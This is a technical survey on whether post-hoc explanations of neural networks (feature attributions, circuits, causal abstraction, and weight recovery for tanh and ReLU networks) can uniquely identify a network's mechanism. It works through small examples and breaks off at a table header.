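# Identifiability and representational power of post-hoc explanations of neural networks

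## Post-hoc explanations and what it means to identify a mechanism

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained neural network's behaviour or inner workings without changing the network. Some methods score the inputs that mattered for a prediction. Others try to recover the network's mechanism, meaning the intermediate steps that turn inputs into outputs and where in the network they happen. An explanation identifies a mechanism when no rival account meets the same criteria equally well. This is stronger than passing a test, because several conflicting accounts may pass the same test.

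A neural network computes its output in layers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) writes this as a chain of functions, where h₁ = f₀(x), hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(hₗ) for each further layer, and the last function returns the output. The vectors h are the hidden activations, which depend on the input. The weights are the learned parameters of the functions f, and they stay fixed after training.

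Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the example of a very small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, and the output is half their sum. For the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden activations are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

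### What an explanation may try to recover

An explanation of this network could describe any of four things. One is the input-output function, here "the maximum of two numbers", which doesn't specify how the network computes the output. Another is the weights, which are the ones, minus ones and halves in the formulas above. The weights provide every low-level fact about a network, but as Geiger and colleagues point out, such facts seldom help a human understand why the network behaves as it does.

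Encoded features lie between these extremes. They are properties of the input that one can read off the activations. In the example, the first hidden neuron is positive exactly when x₁ is larger than x₂, so the network encodes that comparison.

The remaining target is the algorithm. The maximum network might compare the two numbers and copy the larger one, or it might add their absolute difference to their sum and halve the result. Both algorithms give the same output on every input, so only a test inside the network can tell them apart. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) says that a mechanistic explanation needs both a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (its location in the network). In its example of a vision model that recognises rectangles, some neurons detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component checks that four right angles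 are present.

### Identifiability in statistics

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when different values of it always produce different distributions of the observable data. Take the model y = (a+b)x and suppose that noiseless measurements all fall on the line y = 5x. The data then fix a+b at 5, but a = 2 with b = 3 fits them as well as a = −100 with b = 105. More measurements would not help, because they would fall on the same line. *Phenotypic variations in persistence and infectivity*, a paper on epidemic models, makes this point with nearly the same equation. All the pairs that sum to 5 form an equivalence class, the set of candidates that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence.

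One could either find a new kind of measurement that depends on a alone or try to determine only the sum a+b. *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) takes the second approach for a differential equation containing the same sum, which it replaces with a single parameter c that the data do determine.

Sometimes the data leave only a small ambiguity. If the observed quantity is 2a², the data determine the size of a but not its sign, as the beginner's guide *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering* explains. The parameter is then unique up to sign, where "up to" introduces the differences we choose to ignore. That choice needs a reason, because the sign may be irrelevant if a only enters the model squared, but it may matter a great deal if a is a direction of travel.

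### From parameters to explanations

Méloux and colleagues carried the term over to explanations of networks: an explanation is identifiable if, under fixed standards of validity, it is the only one that meets them. A later paper from the same group, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sets out what one has to fix. There must be a distribution μ of questions about the network (for instance, "what is the output if this neuron is set to zero?"), a class E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the error in an explanation's answers. Each explanation e then has an average error

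L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if exactly one e in E reaches the lowest error, up to symmetries that one has accepted beforehand.

Identifiability is therefore a property of the whole task, not of the network alone. When some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it, because any explanation that remains must answer both the old and the new questions correctly. Narrowing E can also shrink the set, but it does so by assumption. A researcher who considers only one algorithm will get a unique answer but learn nothing from its uniqueness, which is why Méloux and colleagues ask authors to report such restrictions as assumptions.

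For networks, the standard harmless change is to reorder the neurons. If we swap the first two hidden neurons of the maximum network, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the new network performs the same computation under a different numbering. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 of a yes/no feature is also harmless. But if two explanations place the same step in different parts of one network, somebody who wanted to edit that step would have to know which is right, while a user who only wants to predict outputs could use either.

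### Representational power

Representational power is the range of functions or mechanisms that an explanation format, or the map linking an explanation to the network, can express. A format with too little power gives different networks the same explanation, while one with too much fits every network. Curve fitting shows both problems. Quite different curves may have the same best-fitting straight line, so the line alone does not identify the curve. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through any ten points with different x-values, so a perfect fit is no evidence about where the points came from.

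A class of explanations with too little representational power often fits poorly, and Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the error that remains even for the best explanation in the class. But a class with too little power can also fit well. On the input (1, 1), the logical AND of two inputs, their logical OR and their average all equal 1. A format that splits the output evenly between the two inputs assigns ½ to each in all three cases, so the values sum exactly to the output but don't distinguish the three functions.

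### Attributions, concepts and circuits

That even split is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature one number for its contribution to a prediction. For a network that adds 1, 2 and 3, a natural attribution is 1, 2 and 3. This attribution is the same whether the network adds the first two numbers first or the last two. Attribution methods can also score internal parts of a network, but Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, object that a single number per part doesn't show what the part combines or what later parts do with the result.

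Concept-based explanations use the network's activations instead. A concept is a human-meaningful property, such as colour, that a network may encode in its activations. In the simplest picture, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. A space with m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network encodes more than m features by giving them overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks. These networks store feature strengths x as h = Wx and, in the formulation given in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

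Three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose b is zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings before the ReLU are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which is their correct value. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature is recovered at half its strength. The overlap therefore does little harm as long as features are rarely active at the same time.

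A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that these entries match the features the network uses, but this can fail even in the plane with three features. The three vectors sum to zero, so w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, and a dictionary with an entry along −w₃ can describe the joint activity of features 1 and 2 with one entry, which is sparser than the true description with two.

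A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a chosen behaviour. Méloux and colleagues require a circuit to contain at least one path from inputs to outputs, and define its error as the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network. Finding a circuit locates the behaviour within the network, but a researcher still has to work out what the circuit's parts compute.

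In *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. A network has one binary input X and two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1. If B is removed by holding it at 0, the output still equals X, and the same is true for A. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all have zero error. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because their roles are symmetrical.

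Interventions can distinguish the candidate circuits. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit {B}, which lacks A, outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}. The example is easy because its builders knew which interventions would separate the candidates. Finding those interventions in a large network is an open problem.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

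A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which swaps internal values between two inputs. The swap changes activations during one run but does not change the weights.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L₁, and then adds z.

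1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L₁. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the activations at L₁ with the recorded ones and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm: set its intermediate sum to 9 and keep z = 3. It returns 12.
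5. Compare. If the network also outputs 12, it has passed this test.

An output of 6 would mean that the swap at L₁ had no effect on the answer. An output of 15 would suggest that L₁ carries all three digits.

Even passing this test would give little evidence that L₁ holds x + y, because other hypotheses predict the same output for these numbers. If L₁ held y + z, the swap would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, the network would add x = 1, and the output would again be 12. If L₁ held x + z, the output would also be 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the hypotheses that L₁ holds x + y, y + z and x + z predict 13, 16 and 15 respectively, so one swap can distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues therefore require agreement for every pair of inputs, which means a million ordered pairs for three digits from 0 to 9. They also require a corresponding check for the location that holds z.

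The same test separates the two algorithms for the maximum network. Suppose the base input is (3, 5) and the source input is (5, 3), and we replace the values of the first two hidden neurons in the base run with their values from the source run. "Compare and copy" predicts 3, because the comparison from the source run selects the first number, which is 3 in the base. "Sum plus absolute difference, halved" predicts 5, which is what the network returns.

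Researchers run many swaps, often on a random sample of pairs, and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as an exact abstraction of the network when IIA is 100%, and an approximate one when it is lower. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output.

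So far each variable of the algorithm has had its own neurons, but variables can also share neurons. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes the AND of two binary inputs and whose two hidden neurons encode those inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) produces the activations (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) produces (0.34, 0.94). If we replace the second input's value in a run on (1, 0) with its value from (0, 1), the algorithm computes 1 AND 1 and outputs 1. Copying the second neuron's activation between the same two runs gives (0.94, 0.94), which no input produces, and the network outputs 0. If we instead undo the rotation first, the activation vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the second coordinate then gives (1, 1), and reapplying the rotation gives (1.28, 0.60), for which the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does.

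The rotation in this example is an alignment map, an invertible function φ that transforms hidden activations h so that separate parts of φ(h) represent the algorithm's variables. An intervention computes φ(h) for the base and the source, swaps the part that represents one variable, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to the network's own coordinates. Part of φ(h) may represent no variable; *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this part as a subspace for activity irrelevant to behaviour. Researchers usually do not know φ in advance, so distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns it by gradient descent, adjusting the map until the swaps have the predicted effects.

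The representational power of φ depends on which maps it is allowed to be. Sutter and colleagues distinguish the identity map, which assigns each variable its own set of neurons, from linear maps such as rotations and from non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. A more expressive family of maps can find variables that a less expressive one misses, but it also gives the search more ways to produce the predicted outputs.

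### Faithfulness and stability

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines faithfulness as how well an explanation fits a model. IIA and circuit error both measure the faithfulness of a single explanation, but not how many other explanations would score as well. A method is stable if it returns the same explanation when repeated with a different random seed or data sample.

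An explanation can be faithful and come from a stable method without being identified. For example, a program that fits y = (a+b)x and always sets a to zero will report a = 0 and b = 5 every time it is run on data from y = 5x, and its predictions will be perfect. But the data determine only the sum a + b, so the reported value of a comes entirely from the program's rule. Stability alone is even weaker evidence of identification, since a method that returned the same picture for every network would be perfectly stable.

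Explanations can be unstable for more than one reason. In the model y = cx, the parameter c is identifiable, yet estimates of it from a few noisy measurements will scatter. More data of the same kind will bring those estimates together, but it will never determine a and b separately in y = (a+b)x. So when two runs of an explanation method disagree, the cause may be sampling error, or the two explanations may fit equally well. Only the second case calls for a different kind of question.

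## What additive explanations can express

Feature attributions are additive, meaning they treat a network's output as a sum of separate contributions from the features. Many networks don't compute such sums, and for small functions we can work out exactly what an additive explanation loses.

### Four attribution methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, where each feature's score is the slope of the output with respect to that feature at the input x. Integrated gradients averages these slopes along a path to x from a reference input x′, the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the straight line as the canonical path. Along it, the score of feature i is

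(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

LIME switches off random subsets of features, records the network's outputs, and fits a weighted linear function to them. Each feature's score is its coefficient in that function.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The players here are features, and the rule needs a value function v(J) for the output when only the features in J are present. In the common "interventional" version, the features in J keep their values from x, the others take random values from a reference distribution, and v(J) is the average output. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the score of feature i among d features as

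Φᵢ = Σ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! · (v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J)),

where the sum runs over all sets J that do not contain i. In other words, we reveal the features in a random order and average the change in v when feature i's turn comes. The scores add up to the prediction minus the mean output.

### Attributions as fitted functions

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that these methods and four others follow the same procedure. Each method uses a class G of simple functions, a distribution of perturbed inputs around x (the neighbourhood) and a loss. The explanation is the function in G with the lowest average loss over the neighbourhood. All eight methods use linear functions for G, so they differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. The table applies the procedure to the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1).

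| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the linear function has to match | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points ever closer to x | Slopes | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | The line from the baseline to x | Slopes | ½, ½ |
| LIME | x with some features switched off | Outputs | ½, ½ |
| KernelSHAP, the usual estimator of SHAP | The same, with different weights | Outputs | ⅜, ⅜ |

Here the baseline for integrated gradients and LIME is (0, 0), and LIME weights all four subsets equally. For SHAP, a feature that is off takes the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. With (0, 0) as its baseline, SHAP would also return ½ and ½.

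LIME's full fit to x₁x₂ is −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is off by ¼ at each of the four binary inputs. No additive function h has a smaller maximum error. Every such h satisfies h(0,0) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(1,1) = 0, but the same sum for x₁x₂ is 1. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is ¼ or more.

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. Let D be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any function in G can achieve. However well an explanation in G fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least D. This is because every function in G has an error of at least D on some input, and one can build a neighbourhood that contains that input. The bound is trivial when the network belongs to G, because D is then zero.

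The choice of neighbourhood also affects benchmark results. Han and colleagues trained networks on life-expectancy and home-credit data, then perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it did best. A perturbation test therefore favours methods that fit the same kind of perturbation. It can also miss a feature's local effect. For sin(πx) at x = 1, setting x to zero leaves the output at 0, even though the slope at x = 1 is −π.

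In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) dispute that SHAP approximates a network locally, because its scores do not depend on how the network behaves close to x. The disagreement is mostly about the word "local". KernelSHAP fits an additive function to the network's outputs, but the inputs it uses can be far from x, such as (0, 0) when x is (1, 1).

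### Two functions with the same SHAP values

Let f = x₁x₂ and g = −½ + ¾(x₁ + x₂), where the features x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Input | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −½ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | ¼ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | ¼ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have the mean ¼ and the prediction 1 at (1, 1). The SHAP values of f there depend on v(∅) = ¼, v({1}) = v({2}) = ½ and v({1,2}) = 1. Feature 1 raises v by ¼ if it comes first and by ½ if it comes second. Its score is the average, ⅜, and by symmetry feature 2 has the same score. For g, v({1}) and v({2}) are ⅝, so each feature raises v by ⅜ in either order and also has a score of ⅜.

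The two explanations are therefore identical, although f and g differ at the other three inputs. A function on two binary features has four free values. The mean and the two scores fix three combinations of these values. The prediction is the sum of the mean and the scores, so it adds no further constraint, and one degree of freedom remains. For any number t, the function with the values 2t, −t, −t and 1 (in the order of the table) has the same explanation at (1, 1). Setting t = 0 gives f, and t = −¼ gives g.

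Background knowledge can shrink this family. If the outputs are known to be probabilities, 2t and −t must both lie between 0 and 1, so t = 0 and the explanation identifies f. This identification depends on the assumption about the outputs, and it works here because f is an extreme case. An explanation at (0, 0) would also separate f from g, but only because the mean and the scores there sum to the prediction, which is 0 for f and −½ for g.

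A function of d binary features has 2ᵈ degrees of freedom, and an additive explanation fixes d + 1 of them. For ten features, 1,013 of the 1,024 dimensions remain open. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, describe the Shapley value as a linear map with "an excessively large null space", so we can add many different functions to a model without changing its scores. This affects rankings too. Suppose we switch features on one at a time and want the order that keeps the output highest along the way. Li and colleagues proved that, for three or more features, one can alter a function so that this order changes but every Shapley value stays the same.

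Their remedy is to replace the Shapley value with nonlinear rules that select the best additive fit. These improved the rankings in their experiments, but d scores still summarise 2ᵈ values, and the best fit may not be unique. In one of their three-feature examples, the scores (0.5, 0.25 + t, 0.25 − t) fit equally well for every t between −0.25 and 0.25, so the method picks the vector with the smallest norm.

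### Recovering additive models

SHAP recovers a model that is additive. If f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), where each component can be any curve, interventional SHAP returns Φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ. Each explanation gives one point on every curve, and explanations at many inputs trace out each curve up to a constant. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model of travel data, where the KernelSHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's curve.

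The guarantee depends on the value function. Conditional SHAP sets v(J) to the expected output given the values of the features in J, so it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model returns x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. At (1, 1), interventional SHAP assigns ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Conditional SHAP assigns ¼ to each, because knowing either feature reveals the output.

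A single explanation can't confirm that a model is additive, as f and g show, but comparing several may reveal that it isn't. In an additive model, a feature's score depends only on that feature's value. For f, the score of x₁ = 1 drops from ⅜ at (1, 1) to ⅛ at (1, 0), so f is not additive. For g, the score is ⅜ at both points.

### Adding interactions

Bordt and von Luxburg extend the format with n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features (k below). They build on a decomposition of f into components f_S, one for each set S of features:

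f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L), summed over all subsets L of S.

For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the constant, the two single-feature components and the pair component are all ¼. For g at the same point, the constant is ¼, the single-feature components are ⅜ each, and the pair component is 0. Ordinary Shapley values divide each interaction evenly among its features, so the value for x₁ is ¼ + ½ · ¼ = ⅜ for f and ⅜ + 0 = ⅜ for g. An explanation of order 2 lists the pair component separately, so it differs between the two functions.

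The even division can also hide a feature completely. In z₁z₂ − z₁z₃, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, z₁ scores zero at (1, 1, 1) because it gains ½ from one interaction and loses ½ from the other. Yet whenever z₂ and z₃ differ, flipping the sign of z₁ flips the sign of the output.

Bordt and von Luxburg proved that explanations of order k recover every model whose components involve at most k features, if the value function v is interventional, or conditional with independent features. When k equals the number of features d, this includes every function. The same function can still be divided into components in different ways. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁x₂ is a single pair interaction of size 1 with no individual effects, whereas the uniform baseline gave four equal parts. Both decompositions are correct, and Bordt and von Luxburg showed that each value function corresponds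 to exactly one decomposition.

A single interaction score can still be ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction may mean that two features substitute for each other, or that one switches the other off. In the logical OR, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the features substitute for each other, while in x₁ − x₁x₂ the second feature switches off the first. With a zero baseline, the interaction score at (1, 1) is −1 in both cases, and only the individual effects differ. They are 1 and 1 for the OR, but 1 and 0 for the switch.

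### What complete recovery costs

For 20 features, an explanation of order 2 contains 211 numbers, counting the constant, and a complete one contains 1,048,576. Computing the complete explanation exactly requires 1,048,576 values of v, each of which is an average over many runs of the network. Bordt and von Luxburg tested how well such interactions can be estimated on checkerboard functions, each of which consists of a single interaction. With up to a million samples per average, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it well, and with small samples, their estimates showed lower-order effects that did not exist.

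More recent methods avoid the full list by assuming that most interactions are negligible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why explanations of language models need interactions. Per-feature methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails", though only the pair is positive. SPEX searches for a small number of large interactions and handles about 1,000 input features. With 100 features there are about 79 million groups of up to five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs of the model to find the important ones.

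*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by a factor of ten by also assuming that large interactions come with large interactions among their subsets. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80% of the relevant subsets were among the largest interactions. However, the paper measured this on interactions that SPEX had found, so the evidence covers only those that a sparse search can detect. The parity of five features would break the assumption, because it has a five-way interaction and none of lower order.

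In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also fit decision trees to the model's outputs and compute the trees' interactions exactly. They then use the same samples to estimate a correction for what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than the earlier estimators. The correction works less well for larger groups, since the bound on its variance grows like dᵏ⁻¹ for interactions of order k ≥ 2, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Without the correction, the method gives the trees' interactions, which may differ from the network's.

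Even when a network's decomposition is known, simple questions about it can be hard to answer. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study networks built as explicit sums of components. They look for the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within a given range. For purely additive networks, the number of calls to a verification program needed to find this set grows only linearly with the number of features. If components can combine several features, the problem can be as hard as for general networks, even when the number of features per component is capped at a constant. They give efficient algorithms for cases where the components overlap little, or where the guarantee is of a stricter kind.

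### Functions that defeat per-feature scores

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the error of explaining simple polynomials with one score per feature. The paper studies networks that produce their own attributions, but its proofs use only the scores, so the bounds also apply to post-hoc attributions. The deletion error of a set of features is the gap between the sum of their scores and the drop in output when we set those features to zero. The insertion error is the gap between the same sum and the rise in output when we add the features to an all-zero input. The paper adds up these errors over all 2ᵈ sets of the d features.

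No additive explanation can pass the deletion test for a product of d ≥ 2 binary features. At the all-ones input, deleting one or more features lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores in every non-empty set would have to sum to 1, which is impossible. You et al. used linear programming to compute the smallest possible total error for 2 to 20 features and conjectured that it grows exponentially. We can also find this error directly. Because the features are interchangeable, some optimal solution gives them all the same score, and for even d the score 2/d is optimal. The total error is then the number of ways to choose d/2 features out of d, minus one: 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty.

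The insertion test is much easier on the same product. An attribution that scores every feature zero has an error only when all the features are inserted at once, so its total error is 1.

You and colleagues use a sum of two overlapping products to show that additive scores can also have unavoidable insertion error. In the smallest case, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the scores 0, 1 and 0 achieve the lowest total insertion error, 2. These scores credit only the shared feature, x₂, although the output also depends on x₁ and x₃. For larger versions, which replace each feature with a block of equal size, they again computed lower bounds on the error and conjectured that it grows exponentially.

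These totals grow partly because the number of sets grows. For the product, the average deletion error per set falls from 0.31 with four features to 0.18 with twenty. For the overlapping products with 18 features, setting every score to zero gives a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets. The results establish that no per-feature scores pass every test, but they don't imply that the typical error gets worse with dimension. They also don't limit a network's accuracy if the coefficients of the sum may depend on the whole input, although You and colleagues suggest they do, because such a network can return the right output while its scores fail the tests.

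Scoring groups of features removes the error. A group loses its score in the deletion test as soon as we delete any member, and gains it in the insertion test only when all members are present. A single group of all the features, with score 1, therefore describes their product exactly, and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} describe x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. You and colleagues proved that a polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of features needs at most m groups for zero error on both tests. But a function of d binary features can have up to 2ᵈ − 1 such sets, as many as a complete list of interactions. Their method learns at most 20 groups from data and limits each to 20% of the features, so it could not form the single group that the product of all features requires.

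## What input-output behaviour determines about weights and representations

Two networks can compute the same function by different steps. Writing ρ for the ReLU, take the formulas

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) and ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1).

Both formulas return 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. The left formula describes a network with two hidden layers of one neuron each, and the right one describes a network with one hidden layer of two neurons. Both come from *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026).

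If two networks compute the same function, LIME, KernelSHAP and any other method that only queries a network will get the same outputs from both. It must therefore return the same explanation for both, or the same distribution of explanations if it samples at random. More queries don't help distinguish the networks, and neither do input gradients, because equal functions have equal gradients. A richer explanation format doesn't help either, since even a complete list of interactions is the same for every network that computes the function.

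### Fairness audits that only query the model

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) define explanations as fair if, among people with the same task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations doesn't depend on a protected attribute such as gender. In a related claim about audits, they propose that for any post-hoc method that only queries the model, some fair model and some unfair model have identical distributions of explanations.

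This doesn't follow from the existence of functionally equal networks. Two such networks get the same explanation for every person, and the definition refers only to the explanations, so it classifies both as fair or both as unfair. The proof sketch instead uses a model that matches an unfair model on ordinary data and a fair one on the points that the auditor's method queries. That shows how an auditor can miss behaviour at unqueried inputs, but if two models' explanations match for every person, the definition still classifies both models the same way.

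The proposition can hold if only the overall mix of explanations has to match. Suppose everyone has the same task-relevant features and there are as many men as women. A fair model might give the explanation "income" for half of each group and "debt" for the other half, while an unfair one gives "income" for all the men and "debt" for all the women. Both models give the same overall mix, but an auditor who knows which person received which explanation would notice the difference.

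Two models can compute the same function even though only one of them uses a protected attribute internally. Suppose one model returns a score s, while another computes s + a in one layer, where a encodes the protected attribute, and subtracts a in the next. Only the second model uses the attribute, and no audit based on queries can detect this. If procedural fairness concerns such internal use, Popoola and Sheppard are right that these methods can't certify it.

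### Permutation and rescaling

The two networks at the start of this section have different architectures. Even if we fix the architecture, different weights can give the same function. For positive x₁ and x₂, the two-neuron network ρ(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₂) returns the larger of the two. On the inputs 5 and 3, its hidden activations are 2 and 3, and its output is 5.

Besides reordering the neurons, we can double the incoming weights of one neuron and halve its outgoing weight, which gives ½ρ(2x₁ − 2x₂) + ρ(x₂). The hidden activations are now 4 and 3, but the output is still 5. Any positive factor c works in place of 2, because ρ(cz) = cρ(z). If the neuron has a bias (a constant added to its input), we also multiply the bias by c.

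A layer of n neurons has n! orderings and n free scale factors. Reordering and rescaling are mostly harmless for an explanation, since each neuron still responds to the same inputs, but rescaling means that the raw size of an activation has no meaning by itself. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) calls any other change of weights that preserves the function a "hidden symmetry". Weights without hidden symmetries are identifiable from the function, up to order and scale.

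### Recovering the weights of tanh networks

The earliest uniqueness results concern networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of the ReLU. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a neuron doesn't change the output. Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous neurons, reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only ways to change the weights without changing the output.

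Fefferman extended this to any number of layers in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). Under his conditions, complete knowledge of the outputs determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and all the weights, up to order and sign. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, explain the idea of the proof. A neuron in the first layer computes tanh(½(wt + θ)), where t is the input. If we allow t to be a complex number, this function becomes infinite at the points

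t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w, for every integer m.

The points where a first-layer neuron's output becomes infinite are evenly spaced. Their spacing, 2πi/w, gives the weight w up to sign, and their position then gives the bias θ. In deeper layers, each neuron's infinities accumulate around those of the neurons that feed it. The number of levels of accumulation gives the network's depth, and the spacing within each cluster gives the weights.

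Without conditions, the theorem would have simple counterexamples. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, just as y = (a+b)x depends only on the sum of a and b. Fefferman and Markel exclude these cases by requiring that all weights and biases be non-zero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights not equal simple fractions. Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy these conditions with probability one.

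### Recovering the weights of ReLU networks

One can work out a ReLU network's weights from the kinks in its function, which occur where a neuron's input crosses zero and the neuron switches on or off. With two input features, these boundaries are straight lines for the first layer, and the equation of each line gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. The boundary of a later neuron bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one, and one can calculate the weight between them from the size of the bend. Rolnick and Körding turned this into a recovery algorithm in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019).

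Grigsby and colleagues restate the conditions under which the weights are supposed to be unique. The boundaries where neurons switch on or off must cross in general position, each switch must change the slope of the output, and the boundaries of any two neurons in adjacent layers must cross somewhere.

These conditions turned out to be insufficient. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a counterexample with three hidden neurons:

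ρ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ρ(−x₁ − 1) + ρ(−x₂ − 1) − 6
= ρ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ρ(x₁ + 1) + ρ(x₂ + 1) − 10.

Each neuron on the right has the same boundary as one on the left but is active on the opposite side. Because ρ(z) − ρ(−z) = z, flipping all three neurons changes the output by the sum of their inputs. That sum is always −4, so adjusting the constant cancels the change. At (3, 1) both networks output −4, but only the first neuron is active in the left network and only the other two in the right. An account of which neurons handle this input would therefore be completely different for the two networks.

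In a network with one hidden layer, this requires an exact cancellation that a small random change of the weights would destroy. Ramakrishnan proved that weights without hidden symmetries are dense in such networks, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given weights. Deeper networks behave differently. The activations u and v that reach a second hidden layer are never negative, and for such values

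ρ(u − v) + ρ(u + 2v) = ρ(v − u) + ρ(2u + v).

Here the neuron with positive weights never switches off, so it can compensate for flipping the other neuron. This remains possible after small changes to the weights. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes this mechanism and, for one class of networks with two hidden layers, fully describes which typical weights produce the same function. It also gives examples of networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the composition is not, so checking layers two at a time can't establish uniqueness.

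Deep networks have simpler hidden symmetries too. Grigsby and colleagues point out that a neuron may never activate, in which case small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. Two neurons in consecutive layers may also never be active together. The weight between them can then vary without effect, because for any input either the earlier neuron outputs zero or the later one is inactive.

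Most of the positive results are about the existence of identifiable weights:

| Source | Architectures covered | What they proved |
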